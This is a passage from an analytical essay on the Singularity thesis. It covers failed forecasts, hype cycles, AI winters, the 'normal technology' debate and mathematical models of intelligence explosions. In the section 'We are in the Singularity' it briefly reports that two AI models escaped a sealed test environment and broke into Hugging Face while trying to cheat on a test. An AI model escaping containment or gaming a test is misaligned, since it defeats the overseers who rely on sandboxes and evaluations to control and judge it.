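The arithmetic so far favors the thesis, but a critic can object that its defenders keep supplying new dates. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between about 13 and 30 years, with an explosion to follow. In 1962 he said 1978, and by 1970, Muehlhauser reports, he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. Others have since proposed later dates. If defenders can always supply another date, they never have to admit they were wrong. And if the thesis fits every possible observation equally well, no observation can support it either, because evidence changes a probability only when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival.

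The definition of the Singularity can be as loose as its predicted date. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* asks how anyone would know whether we had reached it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus applies Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and finds that current AI clearly falls short. That is the right way to settle the question, but it depends on everyone keeping to Good's definition.

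Some critics think belief in the Singularity is religious in character. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, find that neither rational argument nor observation supports it and conclude that believers hold it on faith. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces hopes of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* makes a similar comparison with millenarian movements, which await a sudden transformation of society. The resemblance may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it isn't evidence about whether machines will speed up AI research.

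*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is usually cited as evidence of how believers treat a failed date. The three joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists reported that when neither came, the group believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance and became the standard example of people who can't give up a refuted belief.

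That account is largely false. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and broke up soon afterwards. Martin recanted. Two influential reviews, by J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson, had concluded that religious groups often survive such failures, but Kelly disputes their cases. He finds that, of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart at once and one lost many members. He also suspects that scholars overcount survivors because defunct groups are harder to study.

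Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early forecasts had failed. Such shifts in opinion don't answer the logical objection, though, because a thesis could be empty even if everyone who held it were willing to change their mind.

### Sixty years without validation

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the objection more concrete by setting out what an explosion should have looked like. Progress should have accelerated at some point, and each further gain should have taken less effort as machines took over the work. He argues that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had seen sustained self-improvement. Performance had risen smoothly with computing power, and people had devised every major advance in design. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250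 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exam had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concludes that this record requires a Bayesian update towards scepticism, though he grants that it doesn't rule out acceleration later.

The MMLU figures are weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit, however fast AI is improving overall.

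The larger problem with using the sixty years as evidence is that Good's conditional claim is about what happens once machines can design better machines. If people devised every major advance up to 2025, as El Louadi says, then nobody had such machines for nearly all of that time. The sixty years without an explosion are good evidence about how hard such machines are to build, but poor evidence about what would happen once they existed. They should lower confidence that an explosion will ever happen, mainly by lowering confidence that people can build the machines that would start one.

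El Louadi was right, however, to ask for an upward bend. That part of his argument soon became outdated, because within a year METR estimated that speed at Anthropic had doubled. One doubling is not an explosion, and the gain could level off.

### Tests without a date

The conditional claim can fail in ways that have nothing to do with the calendar. A participant in the 2011 thread gave the simplest test: if human-level AI arrives and no takeoff follows shortly afterwards, we should strongly reduce our estimate that one will ever happen. AI able to do AI research is a better trigger than human-level AI, for the reason Chalmers gave, and it makes several observations relevant:

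- AI takes over the research at a leading company, computing power keeps growing, and several years later progress is no faster than before.
- Progress speeds up and then settles at a new steady rate. The *Summary* of Thorstad's paper gives accelerating growth "for a sustained period" as part of the hypothesis, so a brief spurt would not be enough.
- Each generation of AI improves the next by less than the one before, as in Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent.
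- Cleverer AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Luuk (2026) explores the last possibility in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He breaks the fast route from superintelligence to catastrophic power into six conditions, including the quick acquisition of any knowledge the AI lacks, so that sceptics can say which one they doubt. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses to test but can't make a test run faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time with quick digital tests, and in 902 with tests that took a hundred times as long. Because Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, we can use the result to decide what to measure in a real laboratory, but not to predict what we would find there.

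Seeing whether progress accelerates for several years once AI has taken over AI research could change confidence in the thesis much more than a missed date. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent confidence and thinks this acceleration has an 80 percent chance of happening if the thesis is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Their confidence should rise to 80 percent if progress accelerates and fall to 20 percent if it doesn't, whereas a missed date can only lower it.

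### Why the date was missed

Two forecasts can miss by the same number of years but warrant different drops in confidence. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, notes that hardware improved on the schedule Moravec projected but the abilities he expected didn't appear. His miss therefore counts directly against his assumption that intelligence would follow once computers were powerful enough.

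Good's 1978 is a less clear-cut case. In the same sentence he guessed the cost, at somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion. Even in 2020, by Davidson's account, the computing for the largest AI system had cost only about $4.6 million. Good was wrong about the date and wrong that anyone would spend the money, but nobody had tried what he described. (With the computers of 1978, the money would almost certainly not have been enough.)

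How much a future missed date should count against the thesis also depends on what happens before it. When Davidson counts trials by computing power, each doubling adds about seventy, whether it takes six months or ten years, and a period without growth adds none. If a war or a government ban halted the growth of computing in 2027, the lack of an intelligence explosion by 2030 would be weak evidence against the thesis. It would be serious evidence if computing had grown on trend and AI was doing most of the research.

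Forecasters could blame any failure on stalled inputs, so they need to name the inputs and their expected growth beforehand. Lifland and colleagues partly did this in November, when they made their 2027 forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

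## What do hype and disappointment reveal about the pace of AI?

Enthusiasm for AI has collapsed twice since the 1950s, and newspapers reported it fading again in 2024 and 2025. Some people take a collapse as proof that the technology has stalled. Others take it as a phase that successful technologies go through, and they usually have in mind the hype cycle, a chart that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 as an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner. It has five stages:

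1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone can buy a working product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: a few successes become famous, and more companies try the technology than benefit from it.
3. Trough of disillusionment: early users report poor performance and low returns, and weaker suppliers go out of business.
4. Slope of enlightenment: the surviving suppliers release better versions, and users learn what the technology is good for.
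5. Plateau of productivity: the technology becomes mainstream.

The chart's vertical axis measures expectations, as Gartner explains, and not how well the technology works. If a product improves by 30 percent every year but its buyers expect it to double one year, they will be disappointed even though it improved as fast as ever. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that the hype curve overlies a curve showing how widely people use the technology, and that researchers have barely worked out how the two interact.

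Few technologies follow Gartner's whole hype cycle chart. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found that the data didn't match its reports. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts Gartner had published since 2000 and found that only a handful of technologies had moved through the stages in order. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despair to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. A trough therefore doesn't mean that success will follow, though Gerard, a critic of the chart, complains that promoters of failed technologies use it to claim so.

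Generative AI hasn't followed the curve so far either. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study that looked for signs of disillusionment in investment, use, media coverage and public interest. Media attention fluctuated, but the study found strong growth overall.

### The two AI winters

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. He concluded that no part of AI had achieved the impact its researchers had promised. Programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. The council then stopped supporting AI at most British universities, and the US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI spending. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) dates this first AI winter from 1974 to 1980.

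Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, and DARPA cut its spending again. Research funding dried up, according to The Economist's *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in*, and the field's reputation suffered.

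Loss of funding is the one clear way hype delays progress. Suppose spending on AI research grows by 10 percent a year, then stays flat for six years before growing at the old rate again. Spending would then reach every later level six years late. That delay would matter to someone forecasting a date, but it is much shorter than the error in Good's predicted date of 1978 or Simon's of 1985.

The real delay may have been smaller still, because much of what AI needed came from outside the field. Businesses and households kept buying computers through both winters, so chips kept improving. Some AI research also continued. In 1989, early in the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using methods that became central to AI more than twenty years later.

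A new AI winter could do more damage than earlier ones. AI companies now pay for a large share of the most advanced chips, partly with investors' money, so a loss of confidence could slow both research and the growth of computing power. It is hard to say how likely that is. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which studies how the spread of an innovation can produce booms and busts, finds few quantitative models of how AI spreads.

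### Why large effects come late

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in California, observed that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run, a pattern now called Amara's law. Steady exponential growth can produce this pattern if people expect progress in a straight line. Suppose they expect a technology to gain 5 points a year, but it starts at 1 point and doubles every three years. After ten years they expect 50 points and get 10. After twenty years they expect 100 and get about 100, and after thirty they expect 150 and get 1,024. The growth rate never changed, so early disappointment followed by astonishment is no evidence of an intelligence explosion. Amara's law also sets no length for the short run, and people tend to quote it about technologies that succeeded.

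Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton mills to computers, each lasting about half a century. During an installation phase of twenty or thirty years, investors pour money into the new industry and build more than anyone can yet use. A crash usually follows. In the deployment phase, the rest of the economy reorganises around what the investors built. Britain's railway mania ended in the late 1840s with many shareholders ruined, but people used the track for generations. If AI fits this pattern, a crash would come between the two phases. But AI chips go out of date within years, so an AI crash would leave less of lasting value than the railway crash did.

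Official statistics can also hide a technology's benefits. Suppose a company with 100 staff has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. It pays 100 people but sells only what 90 produce, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The redesign is an investment, but the statistics don't count it as output. When it pays off later, productivity seems to jump. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and rise the productivity J-curve. When they counted the hidden investments that went with computers and software, US productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. The delay can be long. Companies installed a lot of information technology in the 1980s and early 1990s, but MoneyWeek's *The AI boom is on borrowed time* notes that US productivity didn't rise until the late 1990s.

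Perez's phases and the J-curve concern the wider economy, where millions of organisations have to change how they work. An intelligence explosion could begin at a single AI company whose staff already use the newest models. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would delay it mainly by reducing the company's income.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case that adoption sets the pace of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

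Their argument is about how a technology moves from the laboratory into daily life. Narayanan gives an example from programming in a set of slides. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users make simple apps with it, and people may eventually expect software tailored to each of them. A better model directly speeds up only the first step, invention.

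The later steps are slow for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. A product has to be reliable, and an assistant that books the right flight nine times in ten is little use if the traveller has to check every booking. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and professionals want evidence that takes years to collect. Organisations also have to change. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to rearrange their buildings around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects over decades rather than months or years because so many things have to go right.

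Early adoption of AI has been fast, but this doesn't refute the argument about reorganisation. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 percent of US employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Anthropic sells AI, but academic research also finds fast adoption. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80 percent of students at one elite college were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. These students already had the devices, paid nothing, and didn't have to reorganise anything to ask a chatbot for help.

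A stronger reply, set out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that very advanced AI could remove the obstacles itself by learning on the job, adapting to each organisation and solving its own deployment problems. Electric motors, by contrast, couldn't rearrange the factories that used them. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute is about whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. He sees no reason why it shouldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and train the next model on the recordings. That would work better for tasks people repeat than for a research project nobody has tried before.

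In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, which he thinks people should take seriously. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an essay the following month, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. So their framework describes how AI will spread if no explosion occurs, and can't be used to argue that none will.

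### GPT-5 and the talk of a bubble

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many users had expected a large advance but found a modest improvement and a colder tone. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted mistakes in the launch and told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. Later that month, shares in technology companies fell after a group at MIT reported that 95 percent of the organisations it had studied were getting no measurable return from generative AI.

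In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the change of mood strange, even though it brought their essay a surge of readers. They asked how good people's evidence was to begin with if one update to one product could change their view of where AI is going.

Measurements of capability showed no pause. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate was about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, it was four hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. In May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's disappointing launch, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős conjecture on distances.

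Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 after GPT-4, so many users were comparing GPT-5 with a model four months old rather than with GPT-4. OpenAI had also demonstrated a stronger, unreleased model in July, which reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The mood had changed in a similar way a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (2024), published on 5 September, reported that companies were struggling to make AI useful and that years of effort had not stopped chatbots from making things up. One week later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply.

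Neither episode shows whether there is a bubble. Investors can pay too much for a technology that works, as the railway shareholders did. Talk of a bubble concerned prices and profits, and was a poor guide to what the next models could do.

### "We are in the Singularity"

By the summer of 2026 the mood had shifted from disappointment to excitement. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk answered a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity". On a podcast dated 25 July, Altman said much the same and added that he had been waiting for it all his life.

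Altman had gone nearly as far in June 2025, when he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Fortune (2025) suggested he might be right, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code, though only the software around its language model and not the model itself. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* notes that the same post made testable predictions. Altman expected AI to produce new scientific insights by 2026, which it has done in mathematics, and robots doing physical work to be common by 2027, which remains to be seen.

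Marcus objected that neither man had defined the word. He wrote that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly rehiring, and that people could still switch the systems off. He thought current systems could do at most two of the ten tasks he had listed for a bet on whether AI would match the best humans. He expects no Singularity this decade. These are good replies to the claim that the Singularity has already happened. They are less relevant to whether an intelligence explosion is near, because rehiring shows what AI can't do in an ordinary office, and the list includes writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, which an AI researcher wouldn't need to do.

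Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) by pointing out that a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and making it smarter would take a new training run that people start. But Good's argument requires machines that design better machines, not machines that alter themselves while running, so a fixed model would qualify if it did most of the work on its successor. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still run the process. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also says that people still choose the research goals.

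They also deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others any child can do. Chalmers had already allowed for this, because his argument needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he compares our situation to that of an astronaut who falls into a black hole and crosses the point of no return without noticing. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says today's systems can't keep learning from experience.

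If Bostrom is right that the crossing would feel like nothing, then feeling that one has crossed is no evidence either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, from any starting year. Steady exponential growth could therefore produce Altman's sense of living at a decisive moment at any time. To find out whether the growth rate is rising, one has to measure whether the doublings are getting closer together.

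### Why AI springs breed overconfidence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that four mistaken assumptions make people so confident about AI during the field's good times, or AI springs.

One mistaken assumption about AI is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted his brother, who compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree was making progress towards the moon. Another mistaken assumption is that what people find hard must also be hard for machines, but computers beat chess champions long before robots could fold laundry. Words such as "reading" and "understanding" also mislead people when applied to programs that do something much more limited. Finally, Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from having a body and living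 in the world.

Her account explains Simon and Minsky well, but not the forecasters who expected too little between 2018 and 2022. Since she wrote, single models have also learned to do a very wide range of tasks, which makes the monkey a weaker comparison. Narayanan, himself a sceptic, disputes one part of her account, the rule that machines find easy what people find hard, which he calls "neither true nor useful". Her point about bodies matters less for the Singularity thesis than for AI in general, because most AI research happens on computers. But her warning about words applies directly, because "AI does AI research" could describe a system that tunes settings overnight or one that decides what a laboratory should study next.

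### Evidence from interested parties

The sceptics' best point is that hype affects the evidence, because much of what outsiders know about AI's role in building AI comes from companies that benefit when people believe them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to using agents that write entire files, and Anthropic sells those agents. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman announced the Singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that such talk serves "to keep the hype afloat".

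A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, though the claim may still be true. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a company would announce that AI was transforming its research if this were true, and a 60 percent chance if it were false. Someone who thought the claim was 50 percent likely to be true should raise their estimate to only 60 percent after hearing the announcement. If the company would make the announcement in either case, they shouldn't change their estimate at all.

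Some evidence is reliable whatever the company's motives are. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and an outside group can test a model on questions its developer has never seen. Companies can still choose which successes to publish, so it helps to know how many problems they tried. The speed of research inside a company is much harder to check, because outsiders need access to its records, staff and unreleased models. METR had such access at Anthropic, but it could publish its conclusions only with much of the supporting evidence blacked out.

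## If progress is steady, when would an explosion come?

Since the public mood is a poor guide to the pace of AI, forecasters usually extend a measured trend instead. The simplest way is to assume steady growth, meaning growth by the same percentage every year, and work out when it will reach the level at which AI can take over AI research. If a quantity such as computing power now stands at A0, has to reach A*, and grows at the rate g, the wait is

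t = ln(A*/A0) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time.

Suppose AI has to improve 1,000-fold and is doubling every six months. That takes about ten doublings, or five years. If AI actually has to improve 10,000-fold, it needs 3.3 more doublings, which add only 1.7 years. But if the 1,000-fold estimate is right and AI doubles once a year instead of twice, the wait grows from five years to ten. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to errors about the rate of progress than to errors about the required improvement. A forecaster would have to misjudge the required improvement a thousandfold to be off by the same five years.

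In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. These multiply to a little over elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. At elevenfold, a 1,000-fold gain would take just under three years, or about 4.6 years if spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued.

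The formula assumes that the threshold lies on the trend line. Computers improved roughly as Moravec expected without becoming intelligent, so his threshold did not. Genewein and colleagues also caution that if each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute brings only a fixed number of steps each year.

### Adding the feedback

The threshold calculation dates only the moment when an explosion could begin. To model what follows, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

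dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort, since doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

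dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

The sign of ε decides what happens:

- If ε is below zero, AI keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If ε is exactly zero, growth is exponential.
- If ε is above zero, every doubling is quicker than the one before, and A reaches infinity at the date T* = 1/(εg), where g is the growth rate at the start.

To illustrate, Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper by Alan Chan and others, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which makes ε 0.39. If A starts growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, it reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.9 months. If it takes 4.5 months instead, A reaches infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues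 stress that this is not a forecast. Nobody expects software of infinite quality, and the infinity only marks a point that the equation can't describe.

The table shows how many months AI would need for various gains in this model, with the same starting growth rate in every column.

| Gain | ε = −0.39 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 24 | 15 | 13 | 9.9 |
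| 1,000-fold | 230 | 45 | 32 | 15.5 |
| Million-fold | 3,626 | 90 | 49 | 16.6 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 65 | 16.65 |

The first doublings all finish within about six weeks of one another, but the million-fold gain takes three centuries in the first column and less than a year and a half in the last. Someone who watched only the first doubling would have great difficulty telling which column applied.

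The date of the infinity is also sensitive to ε. Halving ε doubles the wait, so ε = 0.1 gives 5.4 years, 0.05 gives 10.8 years and 0.01 gives 54 years. Because ε is the difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in either changes the wait a lot. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, about a fifth lower, the wait would grow from 16.65 months to more than five years, and if λ were 1.00, there would be no infinity.

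The meaning of r varies across the literature. This text uses it for the returns ratio λ/β. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that the returns are 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Under either definition, r has to exceed 1 for an explosion in this model, and with the numbers above the two values happen to be almost equal, at about 1.39. With λ = 3 and β = 2, Ord's r would be 2 and the returns ratio 1.5.

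Real AI research also depends on better chips and money, which have their own feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once and lets higher output fund more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The gap between six years and 16.65 months suggests how much these dates depend on the choice of model.

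### Solomonoff's calculation

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) combined a steady trend with a feedback loop. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million, and that the cost of computing was halving every four years. He wanted ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match all the world's computer scientists. They would have cost $100 billion in 1985, but ten halvings would bring the price down to $100 million by 2025.

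From then on, the artificial computer scientists would help make computers cheaper. Once they matched the human ones in number, the time for prices to halve would fall from four years to two, and more machines would shorten it further. In his equations the number of researchers always reaches infinity, and how soon depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy a whole artificial community at the starting price, the number would reach infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold because most of the growth comes from the falling price.

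Solomonoff thought $10 million a year a reasonable budget, which put the infinity in his equations 11 years after 2025. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high", since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and settled for a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community. His date covered only hardware. The machines also needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take one to fifty years to develop.

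In an afterthought, he added that his price for a brain's worth of hardware might be three to ten times too low. With a four-year halving time, a tenfold error adds 13 years, compared with 1.7 years when the quantity doubles every six months. So a mistake about the threshold is cheap only if the trend is fast. (Solomonoff suspected that another of his errors would roughly cancel this one.)

People usually quote a simpler version, in which successive doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, or four years in total. Ord, like Chalmers, credits it to Solomonoff, although it doesn't appear in the 1985 essay. The simplification is still useful because it shows that the infinity requires doublings to get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

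### Every round takes time

Ord's paper is mostly about that requirement. Equations like dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in software instantly produced better AI researchers. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, in which a company designs a model, trains it, tests it and uses it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

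Suppose every round takes at least a week. Then at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round multiplies ability by a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains are. A finite-time singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds before some date, which is possible only if the time per round shrinks towards zero.

The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough. If rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ... of a year, the total grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If they take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16, ... of a year, the total never exceeds 1.65 years. Moravec had also noticed that the singularity occurs if each generation's speed rises with the square of its number, but not if it rises only in proportion to the number. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about covering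 infinitely many distances in a finite time. He proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times meet the Zeno condition and ability has no upper limit.

The gain per round hardly matters for this result. Ord compares two processes, only the second of which has a singularity. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n, where n is the round number, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but each round adds only 1/n to A.

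Suppose both processes start at A = 1 with a first round of one year. After four rounds, which take just over two years, A has more than 600 digits in the first process and is about 3 in the second. The second process does reach infinity, but only after about a century. Over the next decade, the first process is far more worrying, even though it never has a singularity.

The Singularity thesis, as Good and Chalmers stated it, does not require an infinity. Ord's result therefore rules out a literal singularity in most realistic models, but an intelligence explosion remains possible.

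Ord also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, the measure most charts show. Suppose a company releases a model every January. The first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second 4 times as good, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. Averaged over each year, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. On a chart, progress seems to be heading towards infinity, but each generation still takes a year. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

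A rising growth rate doesn't necessarily lead to a singularity. People may assume it does because, in the simple equation with a fixed exponent, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity. Suppose AI improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continues. Ord points out that this never reaches infinity. Treated as a smooth curve, the total gain would be more than 1,000-fold after one year and about 3 trillion-fold after two.

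Growth of this intermediate kind is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. A continuous model produces it if, for example, dA/dt is proportional to A × log A. That could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as the total grows. The growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

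In continuous models, super-exponential growth avoids a singularity only if it follows a rather special equation. But if improvement comes in rounds that can't be shorter than some minimum length, every super-exponential process avoids a singularity, and Ord considers this kind of growth the default.

### An explosion in phases

Generation times probably can't approach zero. Ord lists improvement loops of very different lengths. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

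He thinks the following sequence plausible if each round improves AI by the same percentage:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. Growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches some limit, and the curve flattens into an S.

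A hypothetical example shows how the second and third of these phases fit together. Suppose each round doubles AI's ability, the first takes twelve months, and every later round takes 20 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum length for a round, the rounds would add up to sixty months and end in a singularity. If no round can take less than a month, AI reaches that minimum after about 56 months, having doubled twelve times and improved about 4,000-fold. It then doubles every month, improving about another 4,000-fold each year, and passes the sixtieth month without a singularity.

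The limit in the last phase could lie almost anywhere. Ord mentions limits on what any reasoner could work out, and limits from energy, silicon chips, neural networks and training data. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth, the kind that heads for infinity, into an S-curve long before the singularity. They don't know when these frictions would begin to slow AI research. Until AI got close, we couldn't tell whether the limit was ten times human ability or a billion times.

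Ord observes that even a constant speed-up could be dramatic. If AI made research ten times faster and then never accelerated it again, society would get a decade's worth of progress every year. This would not be an intelligence explosion as defined here, because progress would not keep accelerating, but it would cause many of the same practical problems.

### What the curve measures

Whether progress counts as steady depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A chess program that gains 40 Elo rating points every year is improving linearly on the Elo scale. But every 400 points multiplies its odds of winning by ten, so its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord sees no obvious fact about which description is right.

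Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up can depend on the scale used to measure it. Taking the logarithm of a quantity turns exponential growth into a straight line, and can turn super-exponential growth into an ordinary exponential. A critic and a defender of the thesis could therefore each choose a natural scale that supports their view.

A singularity is harder to remove in this way. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. Ord regards this as a practical advantage of asking about singularities instead of super-exponential growth. But this advantage is lost when one of the two measures has a maximum.

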